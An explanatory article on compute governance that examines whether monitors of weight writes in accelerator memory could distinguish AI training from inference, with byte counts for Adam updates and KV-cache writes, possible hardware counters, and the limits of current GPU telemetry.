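# Detecting AI training by watching model weights change in accelerator memory

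## Training, inference and the reason to tell them apart

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which sit in the chip's memory while the model runs. Training changes the weights repeatedly, whereas ordinary use of a finished model only reads them. A monitor that could detect whether the weights keep changing might therefore let a regulator or a rival state determine whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one. The proposal to detect training this way belongs to compute governance, the branch of AI policy that works through chips and data centres because they are easier to find and count than data or algorithms.

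### What training changes and inference leaves alone

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Training sets the weights automatically, starting with more or less random values and adjusting them step by step towards values that give good outputs.

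Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide each training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update. In the forward pass the chip runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how far the outputs fall from the right answers. This measure is the loss. In the backward pass the chip works from the output back towards the input and computes a gradient for every weight: the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that weight rose slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. The update then moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

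new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.5000, its gradient is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the new weight is 0.4998. The chip writes that value over the old one, does the same for all the other weights, and starts on the next batch.

In practice, most training uses a refined version of this rule. Adam, the best-known method for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the weight's next change. Training rewrites these averages, called the optimizer state, at every update, but the optimizer state isn't needed to run the finished model.

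Inference is the forward pass alone. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a hardware tutorial, uses the term for running the program with the weights determined by training. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and needs a forward pass for each. To avoid repeating its work on earlier tokens, it stores some intermediate results for each one in a region of memory called the KV ("keys and values") cache. The cache grows with the text, and the chip reuses the space when the conversation ends.

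All of this normally sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged beside the processor of an AI accelerator. The processor's own memory is small, so it has to read the weights from HBM on every pass. NVIDIA's H200, a current data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of HBM. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, leaving almost no room for other data. Operators therefore split large models across several chips.

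| Contents of HBM | During training | During inference |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Read in both passes, new values at every update | Read in every forward pass, no new values |
| Gradients | New values at every step | None |
| Optimizer state | New values at every update | None |
| Other intermediate results (activations) | Stay until the backward pass has used them | Disappear almost at once |
| KV cache | Usually none | Grows with every token |

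*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a study of how to protect models from theft, describes the weights of a deployed model as a read-only store: the server copies them into HBM when the service starts, every forward pass reads them, and nothing modifies them while the service runs. Training both reads and writes the weights, and it also writes heavily to gradients and optimizer state, according to *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025).

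Training also tends to need more total memory than inference. *Breaking On-device Training Memory Wall* (2023), a survey of training on small devices, puts the difference at 5 to 100 times. In a data centre, high memory use is weaker evidence of training, because an inference server can fill any spare memory with KV cache.

### The idea in its simplest form

Weights that keep changing suggest training rather than inference, during which they would normally stay fixed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) covered this idea in one row of an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They rated its feasibility as "medium" and estimated that it would take less than three years to develop, but found it unclear how to implement it or how reliable it would be.

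To detect training, a monitor has to check that the weights themselves are changing and that they keep changing. An inference chip writes to its memory constantly, because every new token adds to the KV cache, so changes in memory alone don't show that a chip is training. The monitor has to know, or work out, which part of memory holds the weights. An operator who swaps one finished model for another also overwrites the old weights, but only once, and the new weights then stay the same.

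*A Co-design view of Compute in-Memory with Non-Volatile Elements for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the forward and backward passes leave the weights unchanged and only the update alters them. In the middle of a training step, a chip's weights can therefore look just as static as they would during inference, so any monitor must watch long enough to catch an update. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) counts a five-second measurement window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step.

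### Why rules treat the two differently

People want to tell training from inference because rules, some in force and some only proposed, cover large training runs but mostly don't cover running existing models. These rules measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips perform. Scher and Thiergart call the size of a training run a proxy for risk that holds only some of the time. But a government can set a limit on size before the model exists, when nobody can yet test what it can do.

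*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Act allows developers to train such a model, but they must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The number of people who later use the model does not affect the count, because serving them is inference. Ansari objects that the scheme relies on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check that a figure is right or that a developer has disclosed every run.

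The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that thinks creating superhuman AI early would probably cause human extinction, has proposed a much stricter scheme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI published in November 2025, sets out a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility.

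Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. At the same rate per chip, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take sixteen chips twenty years and some 1,200 chips about a hundred days.

The draft treaty defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first long run on a large dataset. This makes training roughly anything that changes the weights. The treaty also sets a lower cap, 10^23 operations, on further training of existing models. Many of these models have public weights that no treaty could recall, but a treaty could still try to limit how much anyone improves them. A monitor that recognised only the first long run would therefore miss some of the training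 the treaty forbids.

Shutting off every chip would ensure that none was training, but it would also stop the useful work that existing models do, which Scher and colleagues want to keep. They also think it is much easier to check whether someone is making a new model than to check that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous. This case for allowing inference holds only while existing models are safe enough to run. Scher and colleagues say that once a model could do catastrophic harm through use alone, or could do much of the work of AI research, the rules would have to cover inference too, with more invasive controls. They judged that the models of August 2025 had not clearly reached this point, and that judgement needs to be revisited with each new generation.

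The thresholds also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A fixed limit would therefore allow stronger models every year, while lowering the limit to keep pace would require the verifier to detect ever smaller training runs.

### How much, what kind and with what content

A threshold such as 10^25 raises more than one question about a chip's work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates three. The first, compute accounting, is how much computation took place. The second, workload classification, is whether the computation was for AI and, if so, which stage of a model's life it belonged to. The third, detailed workload verification, is about the content of the work, for instance whether the training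 data included material on building weapons, or whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) drew the same distinctions for cloud companies a year earlier, and its example shows why adding up a customer's computation is not enough. A customer with a given set of accelerators can spend the same amount of computation on one large training run, on several small ones, or on serving a finished model to the public. The total is only an upper limit on the size of any single run. If it is below the threshold, there is no need to classify the work. But a company with tens of thousands of chips will soon pass any threshold under discussion, and someone must then determine how much of the total was training.

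Watching weights change is a way to classify a workload as training or inference. It does not by itself measure the number of operations, and it does not reveal what the training data contained.

### Who is watching whom

Every version of the problem involves an operator, who runs the accelerators, and a verifier, who wants to know what the accelerators are doing. The difficulty of the verifier's job depends a good deal on who the two are.

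A cloud company watching a tenant is in the best position. The tenant decides what the chips run and so counts as the operator here, but the cloud company owns the machines. In Rahman and Tajdari's account, the tenant controls its own programs but not the hardware, the host's operating system, or the software that divides the machine among customers. The company already records which chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. By design, it usually cannot see the customer's code or data. A tenant who wants to hide a large run can also split it among several cloud companies so that each sees only a harmless piece. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the regulator.

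When a regulator watches a company that owns its chips, that advantage disappears. The company controls all the software and may be able to falsify whatever it reports, so the regulator needs some protection in the hardware itself. Cloud companies can end up in the same position. Several of the largest build their own AI models or have close financial ties to a firm that does, and Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company and an AI firm with such ties have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. But the regulator has the law behind it, and MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work observes that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break laws, and that some tools designed for treaties would be overkill for them.

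If a treaty bans large training runs and one state insists that its chips are only doing inference, the other needs a way to check, and it must assume that a government with a large budget is trying to deceive it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a government could accept 20% slower training if that made it look like inference. Code and weights may by then be among a state's most closely guarded secrets, which makes it hard to let inspectors read the code. This is much of the appeal of a method that would show whether chips are training and reveal little else. The lack of a good method also has the most serious consequences between states, because under the MIRI draft, chips whose use the inspectors cannot verify must be switched off.

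### What exists so far

Related schemes go back at least to 2023, when Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save snapshots of a model's weights during training for later checking. In 2026, research teams including Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, tested classifiers that infer training from a chip's power draw and other outward signs. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared et al., 2026) explored measurements for cases where the verifier can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. None of this work counts writes to a model's weights, and as of December 2026 no one appears to have published a working monitor that does.

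## What a weight update does to memory

The data layout of training software shows roughly what a monitor would record if it tracked writes to the weights. An update overwrites every weight, along with several times as much supporting data, within about a hundredth of a second. An inference chip can write as many bytes over a minute as a training chip's updates do, but to other parts of memory.

### Sixteen bytes for every weight

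Most large models train in mixed precision. The chip runs the forward and backward passes with 16-bit numbers, which are small and fast to multiply, and makes the update with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) describes how much memory this takes with the Adam optimizer. Each weight needs 2 bytes for its 16-bit value, 2 bytes for its gradient, and 12 bytes for the optimizer: 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages. The total is 16 bytes, compared with 2 for the weight alone. GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, takes up 3 gigabytes (GB) as a finished model and at least 24 GB in training, not counting activations.

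The same sum appears in *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), so it is still the usual starting point. NVIDIA's documentation page *Mixed-Precision Training* also describes a variant that keeps weights, gradients and both averages in 32 bits, or 4 bytes each, which again totals 16 bytes per weight.

Training needs the 32-bit copy because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to record small updates. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number below 0.5 is about 0.498. An update that moves a weight from 0.5000 to 0.4998 would round back to 0.5. The 32-bit copy keeps each small change, and after five such updates the total is large enough for the 16-bit weight to drop to 0.498.

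Many writes to the 16-bit weights put back the value that was already there. A monitor that counted writes would register all five updates, but one that compared the 16-bit values would detect only the fifth, even though the 32-bit copy changed every time.

### One training step

The forward pass reads the 16-bit weights without changing them, but it writes activations, the intermediate results the backward pass needs. Activations can take up more memory than the weights. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues estimate that these take up about 60 GB for GPT-2 with a batch of 32 passages of about a thousand tokens each. Developers often save only some of the activations and recompute the rest later, which cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB and adds about a third to the computation.

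The backward pass reads the weights a second time, and a third if it has to recompute activations. It also reads the saved activations and writes a gradient for each weight. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase et al., 2021) uses these minimum counts of reads and writes to calculate how much memory bandwidth training needs.

Then comes the update. Leaving out two small corrections, Adam does the following for each weight w with gradient g:

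m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

w ← w − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is the running average of gradients and v is the running average of their squares. The constants β₁ and β₂, often 0.9 and 0.95 for language models, set how slowly the averages move, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each line reads an old value from memory and overwrites it with a new one. Even a weight whose gradient is zero normally gets new averages, because the old ones shrink by a fixed factor.

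The update therefore reads 14 bytes per weight, 2 for the gradient and 12 for the 32-bit copy and the averages. It also writes 14 bytes, 12 for the new values of the 32-bit copy and the averages and 2 for a new 16-bit weight. The 16-bit weight needs replacing because the optimizer changes the 32-bit copy while the forward pass uses the 16-bit one, as *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) explains.

| Phase | Bytes read per weight | Bytes written per weight |
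|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2 (weight) | 0 |
| Backward pass | 2 (weight), or 4 with recomputation | 2 (gradient) |
| Update | 14 (gradient, 32-bit copy, two averages) | 14 (32-bit copy, two averages, 16-bit weight) |

These figures don't include activations or the copies that chips send one another when they share a model. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) describes a common arrangement, fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip permanently holds only a share of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. Before computing a layer (one of the blocks of calculation that make up the network), the chip gathers that layer's weights from the other chips into temporary memory. It deletes them after use and gathers them again for the backward pass. At the end of the step, it updates only its own share.

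*ZeRO++* (2023) describes the same cycle in a related system. So in each step, nearly the whole model passes through every chip's temporary memory twice without any weight changing. A monitor that counted every arrival of weights as an update would greatly overcount updates.

### An 8-billion-weight example

Suppose eight H100 chips share the training of a model with 8 billion weights. Each chip updates one billion of them and holds 16 GB of data for that purpose. At every update it reads 14 GB and writes 14 GB. The H100's memory can move about 3.35 terabytes a second, so moving these 28 GB takes a little over 8 milliseconds.

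Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report a measurement in *FlashOptim* that suggests the estimate is about right. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of this size, on H100s and timed the standard Adam update at 12.5 milliseconds. Their baseline kept gradients in 32 bits, which changes the split to 16 bytes read and 12 written but leaves the total at 28. They don't say how many chips they used for this test, so their measurement is only roughly comparable with the estimate.

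The rest of the step takes much longer than the update. In *TorchTitan* (2024), a study of training software, eight H100s trained the same model at 6,258 to 9,409 tokens a second per chip, with two passages per chip in each step. If each passage has 8,192 tokens, a step lasts between 1.7 and 2.6 seconds, and the update takes less than one per cent of that time. Kurzynski and colleagues likewise found that the update was a marginal part of the step when they trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on eight AMD MI300X chips. The update took the same time whatever the batch size or passage length, because the number of weights stayed the same.

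Averaged over a two-second step, the 14 GB of update writes come to 7 GB a second.

### What inference writes

An inference chip writes mainly to its KV cache. For Llama 3 8B, the size of each token's entry follows from the model's design. The model has 32 layers, and in each layer it stores keys and values for 8 "heads", parallel units that each use 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

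32 layers × 2 (keys and values) × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes,

or 128 KiB. A chip that handles 20,000 tokens a second, counting both the prompts it takes in and the text it generates, therefore writes about 2.6 GB a second to the cache.

Reads are far larger, although one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of many conversations. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), which proposes streaming weights to chips over optical fibre, gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights. Each token requires reading 140 GB of weights, while everything else the chip moves comes to less than 1.4 GB. This holds for small and medium batches, but reading the KV cache takes a larger share when many long conversations are in progress.

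*Managed-Retention Memory* (Legtchenko, Stefanovici et al., 2025) estimates that inference reads more than a thousand bytes for every byte it writes. According to the paper, inference software never modifies weights or cache entries in place. It adds new entries to the end of the cache and overwrites the weights only when the operator replaces the whole model, typically after hours or longer.

Their ratio is calculated from the sizes of the data, and nobody measured it on a live server, but the Llama example provides an easy check. To add one token to each of 200 conversations of 2,000 tokens, the chip reads 16 GB of weights and about 52 GB of cache, and writes 26 MB of new cache entries. That is about 2,600 bytes read for each byte written, even with a large batch. The count leaves out activations, which are small and short-lived during inference.

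Several groups of memory designers want to build hardware around this pattern. High-bandwidth flash is a proposed type of memory, related to HBM, that uses flash storage, which holds much more data but wears out when rewritten. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, recommend it for weights, which are frozen during inference, and rule it out for the KV cache, which changes with every token. *FLINT* (2026) treats the flash as read-only memory for weights and leaves the cache and activations in HBM. *SlipStream* (2026) divides the data the same way.

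*SlipStream* gives the life of a flash cell as 10,000 to 100,000 rewrites. A server that loaded a new model every hour would take more than a year to reach the lower figure. Without spare cells to share the wear, a training run that updated its weights in flash every two seconds would reach the lower figure in under six hours and the higher one in a little over two days. These are design studies and simulations, so they don't prove how every inference server behaves. But the designs would fail quickly if ordinary inference rewrote its weights often, and their designers had no stake in monitoring.

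### Why counting bytes is not enough

The simplest signal a monitor could use is write volume, the total bytes a chip writes per second. In the examples above, training updates write 7 GB a second and KV cache updates write 2.6 GB. The gap is less than threefold, and ordinary design choices can close or reverse it.

Llama 3 saves memory by making its 32 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Without this sharing, a model of the same shape running at the same speed would write four times as much to its cache, or about 10.5 GB a second, which is more than the training updates write.

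Large training runs also update less often. *TorchTitan* reports training a model with 405 billion weights on 512 H100s at 100 to 130 tokens a second per chip. If the passages again had 8,192 tokens, each step took about 16 to 20 seconds. Each chip updated about 800 million weights, so at 14 bytes per weight it wrote about 11 GB per step, or 0.5 to 0.7 GB a second. Counting only these update writes, a chip in a very large training run writes less data per second than one serving a small chatbot.

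The 14 bytes can also vary. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues store the averages in 8 bits each and replace the 32-bit copy with a 16-bit weight and an 8-bit correction. This cuts the memory for each weight from 16 bytes to 7 and, by the same count, the writes at each update from 14 bytes to 5. They found no measurable loss of quality in their tests and publicly released the software. *M+Adam* (2026) eliminates the 32-bit copy by a different method. An operator could adopt such methods to save memory, without intending to hide anything.

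Counting all writes instead of only updates would raise the training figure, since the gathered copies in the eight-chip example add up to 32 GB per step. But that amount depends on how the operator splits the model. Activations also add to the totals for both training and inference, and how much they add depends on how much the software keeps inside the processor.

The update's share of memory traffic doesn't help much in detecting training, because it varies widely. In *GradPIM*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2021) calculated this share for ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, as 22.4% when all numbers had 32 bits and 45.9% with a mixture of 8 and 32 bits. The share about doubled even though the number of weights stayed the same. It would differ again for a language model trained on long passages, which writes more activations.

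### Overwriting the same weights in a regular cycle

Repeated overwriting of the same region is a better signal. Training writes a new value to a weight's address at every update, while inference reads the same value thousands of times.

The monitor still has to identify the region that holds the weights. Inference software reuses cache space and may write activations to the same temporary memory in every pass. Sharded training also uses temporary memory, which holds one layer's weights after another. A monitor that flagged any address whose contents change often would flag nearly every busy chip. It needs to find a large region that the chip reads throughout a forward pass, that keeps its contents between updates, and that receives new values nearly everywhere during an update.

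Some training systems leave no such region in HBM. *ZeRO-Offload* keeps the 32-bit copy and the averages in the host computer's memory and runs the update there, so HBM receives only the new 16-bit weights. *ZeRO-Infinity* can also keep the weights in the host's memory or on its solid-state drives, bringing in each layer shortly before the chip uses it. The links to the host are much slower than HBM, yet Rajbhandari and colleagues reached 40% of peak speed on 512 of NVIDIA's older V100 chips. On such a system, a monitor confined to HBM would detect weights arriving in temporary memory and would have to compare the values that arrived for the same layer in successive steps.

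The regular timing of the updates is further evidence of training. Every step ends with an update of about the same length, and steps come at nearly equal intervals as long as the batch size stays the same. Gargiulo and Kulp could pick out the update in a chip's power draw. Regular timing alone is weak evidence because inference is regular too. In the example of 200 conversations, the chip starts a new pass through the model about every 20 milliseconds. Regular timing is more informative when the writes being timed change the weights.

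The interval between updates varies widely, and the operator controls it. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues used about 5.2 million tokens per step in their Llama training. At *TorchTitan*'s speeds, eight H100s would take 70 to 100 seconds to complete one such step. Five seconds of monitoring would usually capture no update, and establishing a cycle would take several minutes. An update can also change much less of the memory, since some methods train only a small set of added weights.

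The chip can also spread the update over the whole backward pass. With a technique called gradient release, which Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues also support, it updates each group of weights as soon as its gradient is ready and then frees the memory that held the gradient. A monitor of total traffic would then no longer show a short peak at the end of the step. Each weight would still receive one new value per step, so a monitor that followed individual addresses could still detect the cycle.

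## Counting writes in the memory hardware

To track writes to individual addresses, a monitor must sit on the write path from the processor to HBM. Several components on that path already handle the address of every write, and two published designs for secure accelerators also keep a running count of weight updates. No data-centre GPU on the market appears to report such a count. The hardware also does not record which addresses hold weights, and this is harder to fix than the missing counters.

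### From the processor to HBM

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, such as one that multiplies two matrices or one that applies Adam to a group of weights. When a kernel computes a new weight, it executes a store instruction, which specifies the value and the address to write it to. This address is virtual, meaning that it belongs to the program's own numbering of memory. The hardware translates it into a physical address, which identifies a location in HBM.

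On AMD's chips, circuits next to each processor core merge neighbouring stores into fewer requests and then translate their addresses from virtual to physical, according to AMD's documentation page *Vector L1 cache (vL1D)*. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the path to memory on NVIDIA's chips. Requests go from a small L1 cache in each core, across an on-chip network, to a larger L2 cache that all the cores share, and then to memory. The L2 cache has many slices and the memory has many channels, and a request's address determines which slice and channel handle it.

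The L2 cache holds new values for a while and usually writes them to HBM only when it needs the space. In *Device memory store sectors*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user's kernel sent about 10.5 million small blocks of data to the L2 cache, but only about 333,000, or 3%, reached HBM. A counter at the memory could therefore miss most of what some programs write. It would miss very little of a large optimizer update, however, because updating one billion weights produces 14 GB of new values and the H100's L2 cache holds only 50 MB. Nearly all of those values have to move to HBM while the update is still running.

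The last stop before HBM is the memory controller, which converts the physical address into a channel, bank and row and schedules the transfer.

| Point on the path | Address | What else a monitor could record there |
|---|---|---|
| Store instruction | Virtual | The value, its exact size and the kernel that wrote it |
| Address translation | Virtual and physical | The page of memory and whether the request is a write |
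| L2 cache | Physical | Merged blocks, including repeated writes that never reach HBM |
| Memory controller | Physical | Time, size and data of every transfer to HBM (in encrypted form if the chip encrypts its memory) |

The memory controller gives the most complete record of writes, because data arriving from other chips or the host computer must also pass through it. But it has no information about programs or their virtual addresses, which would help a monitor identify the data.

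### A counter for each region

A hypothetical memory controller that kept one write counter for every 2 MB of an H100's 80 GB would need about 40,000 counters. At 4 bytes each, they would take up about 160 KB, which is tiny compared with the L2 cache. The figures from the earlier examples show roughly what these counters would record.

When eight H100s train a model with 8 billion weights, each chip's share of the 16-bit weights fills about 950 of these regions. The 32-bit copy and Adam's averages fill another 5,700. At every update, each chip writes all these regions from end to end within about ten milliseconds.

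How often a chip overwrites each memory region would not be enough to identify training. An inference chip with 60 GB of KV cache that writes 2.6 GB a second goes through the whole cache in about 23 seconds. It therefore overwrites each region almost as often as a chip in the 405-billion-weight training run, where a step took 16 to 20 seconds. The timing differs, because cache regions fill up at scattered moments as conversations grow and end, while a training update rewrites thousands of regions together unless the operator uses gradient release.

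Counting reads as well would make the pattern clearer, especially for the optimizer state. The chip normally reads and writes each of those 5,700 regions just once per step, but it rereads a conversation's KV cache entries for every new token. The optimizer state may therefore be easier to recognise than the weights, at least when the operator keeps it in HBM.

Existing counters can't replace this design. Wang and colleagues found that NVIDIA's chips count events separately for each core, L2 slice and memory channel, but that NVIDIA's profiling tools add the values together before reporting them. Their own tool, UnitSight, recovers the separate values and covers 2,785 kinds of count on the H100. However, a channel's count can't be tied to one region of memory, because chips deliberately spread neighbouring addresses over many channels to use them in parallel. AMD's *L2 cache (TCC)* documentation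 lists 32 cache channels for the MI200 series, with addresses interleaved every 256 bytes, so 8 kilobytes of consecutive data reach all 32. Every channel's total therefore combines traffic from weights, optimizer state and KV cache.

### Marks on modified pages

A simpler design would record only whether a page of memory has changed. Ordinary computer processors already do this. The table that translates virtual addresses has a "dirty bit" for each page, and the processor sets it when a program writes to the page. Operating systems use the bit to decide which pages to save to disk, and cloud software can use it to find which pages have changed while it moves a running virtual machine to another server.

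A training monitor could clear all the marks, wait a second, and then list the pages that had been marked again. The pages that hold weights would stay unmarked for hours during inference, but during training they would all be marked in any interval that contained an update. With 2 MB pages, the marks for 80 GB of memory would fit in 5 kilobytes. This use of page marks is hypothetical, like the region counters.

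A page gets the same mark after one small write as after a complete overwrite. If a 2 MB page holds mostly weights and a small buffer that the program constantly writes to, the page will be marked in every interval, even during inference. Pages of 4 KB would reduce this problem and still need only about 2.4 MB of marks, but most of the extra detail would be useless for weights stored together in blocks of many megabytes.

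If the translation hardware beside the cores sets the mark, it could miss data that other chips or the host write into HBM by another route, such as the new weights in *ZeRO-Offload*.

### Version numbers in secure accelerators

Some chips that encrypt their memory already have to count writes. The usual method, counter-mode encryption, turns a block of data U at physical address PA into an encrypted block V:

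V = U ⊕ AES(key, PA, VN)

AES, a standard cipher, here produces a string of random-looking bits from a secret key, the address and a version number, VN. The symbol ⊕ means the chip compares this string with the data bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. If the chip used the same string for two successive values at one address, an eavesdropper could compare the two encrypted blocks and learn which bits had changed. The version number prevents this by going up at every write.

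A general-purpose processor may write to any block of memory at any time, so it needs a separate version number for each block. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Intel's SGX, which keeps a 56-bit number for every 64-byte block, adding 11% to storage and memory traffic. On an 80 GB accelerator, the numbers alone would take up nearly 9 GB. They would also count the writes to every block, which is far more detail than any monitor of training would need. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) still describes storing version numbers in external memory as typical.

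*MgX* avoids most of this overhead because neural networks access memory in a predictable pattern. All the weights change together, so they can share one version number. That number stays constant during inference and goes up by one at every update during training. The design keeps it in an on-chip register, CTR_W. A second register, CTR_I, counts inputs during inference and iterations during training.

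A verifier who could read both registers could directly tell training from inference. During training, CTR_I and CTR_W would rise together, while during inference only CTR_I would rise. CTR_W also rises when the operator loads a new model, so a single increase doesn't prove that training took place. But a server that loaded a new model every hour would add only 24 to CTR_W per day, while a training run with two-second steps would add 43,200.

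*GuardNN* (2020), from the same group, follows the same rule for weights. Hua and colleagues built a prototype on a reprogrammable chip by adding encryption to an open-source inference accelerator. The prototype slowed four image-recognition networks by at most 3.1%. They tested training only in simulation, where full protection added 2.3% to memory traffic, compared with 37.8% for the conventional method. The evidence for *MgX* also comes from simulation, which showed a slowdown of less than 1% for both training and inference. So the weight-update counter is a detailed design that has not run during real training on a chip.

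Today's leading GPUs don't have version numbers of this kind. Jain and colleagues explain that confidential computing on NVIDIA's recent chips, a mode that isolates a customer's work from the cloud company, restricts who can read HBM but leaves its contents unencrypted. They think encryption would slow every memory access too much. The low overheads reported in *GuardNN* and *MgX* give some reason to doubt this, although those figures come from much smaller chips and from simulations.

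A more basic difficulty in using these registers to detect training is that an operator hiding a training run would not want the version numbers to be right. Both designs protect the owner of the data from other people, so they were built for an owner who does want accurate numbers. In *GuardNN*, the counter CTR_W goes up when the chip executes a SetWeight instruction, and software on the untrusted host decides which instructions to send. If that software could store new weights as ordinary intermediate results, CTR_W might never go up. Using a single counter also assumes that the whole model changes at once. For a method that trains a few added weights and leaves the rest fixed, the chip would need a separate count for the added ones.

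### What current GPUs report

The standard readings are much coarser than those from any of these designs. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, reports how busy the memory is, how much of it is in use, and other figures such as power draw. Rahman and Tajdari used nine such readings as input to their classifier. NVIDIA's tool for managing data-centre GPUs reports "DRAM activity", the share of clock cycles with any memory traffic. This single percentage combines reads with writes across all addresses, so a chip reading weights for a second can have the same score as one writing them.

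A newer NVML interface, available since the Hopper generation (which includes the H100), calculates its figures from counters that run continuously. It therefore doesn't miss short peaks in load, according to *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026). But users can't retrieve the raw counts, and samples must be at least 100 milliseconds apart, so an update that lasts about ten milliseconds would be averaged with at least 90 milliseconds of other work.

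Developers who want more detail use profilers. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute separately counts bytes read from memory and bytes written to it, according to *Profiling device memory bandwidth utilization*, another thread on the company's forum. A reply in *How to measure the number of HBM bytes read/written for a kernel?* says the tool shows these counts only for a whole kernel or a chosen range of work, not as regular samples over time. AMD's profiler counts the blocks that the L2 cache writes back to memory. A monitor could use such counts to find kernels that write about as much as they read, as the Adam update does, but it would have only a total for each kernel, with no addresses.

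Profiling can also be extremely slow. In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used Nsight Compute to collect 24 counters per kernel, which they used to check claims about a model's size. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of this scheme at 1,200 to 5,300%, so an hour of work would take 13 to 54 hours. The *Wave* code repository describes tests on an H100 and two consumer GPUs in which models generated only two tokens. The scheme concerns inference and is not meant to detect training.

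Most of this overhead probably comes from the profiler's method. *KEET* (2026), a system that explains GPU performance with language models, describes Nsight Compute as running each kernel several times and collecting different measurements on each pass. Dedicated circuits do the counting, and Wang and colleagues found that a kernel can read some of its own core's counters with a single instruction before and after a stretch of code. A counter built for monitoring should therefore add far less than 1,200% overhead, though nobody has measured one.

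A verifier could also profile only occasionally. If one kernel in a thousand ran under the profiler and each took 13 to 54 times as long as usual, the average slowdown would be about 1 to 5%. Detection would take longer, because the sample would have to include update kernels, which take up less than 1% of the time in a typical step.

Profilers can also interfere with routine monitoring. NVIDIA tells administrators to pause its monitoring tool when a profiler needs the same hardware, which leaves the paused readings blank. Ansari considers existing performance counters the cheapest starting point for governance but the weakest against a determined adversary, because their makers designed them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware.

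### Why the weights are hard to find

Even perfect counters would only show that the chip wrote to certain addresses. Whether those addresses hold weights depends on where the software puts data while it runs.

PyTorch, the most common software for building and training models, reserves large blocks of GPU memory and divides them up itself. When a program finishes with an array, PyTorch usually keeps the space and reuses it for another array. One address can hold activations during the forward pass and gradients a moment later. Jain and colleagues note that the same physical pages may even hold one user's data and later another's. The GPU's driver records the large blocks but not what PyTorch has put in them.

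During inference, the weights are easier to find than most data because they stay where the software first put them. Jain and colleagues found that the usual software placed a model in long unbroken stretches of physical memory. Contiguous physical pages backed 91% of virtual address ranges for Llama 3.1 8B and 96% for the 14-billion-weight Qwen 3. A monitor could look for a stretch of about the right length that the chip reads in the same order on every pass.

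This search becomes harder when several chips share a model. Each chip may hold a few complete layers or a slice of every layer, and predicting the size and order of the stretches requires knowing which. Some models also use only part of their weights for each token. One of the Qwen models in the same tests uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion weights at a time. A chip running such a model for few users may leave large blocks of weights unread for many passes, so a monitor that identifies weights as whatever the chip reads on every pass would miss those blocks.

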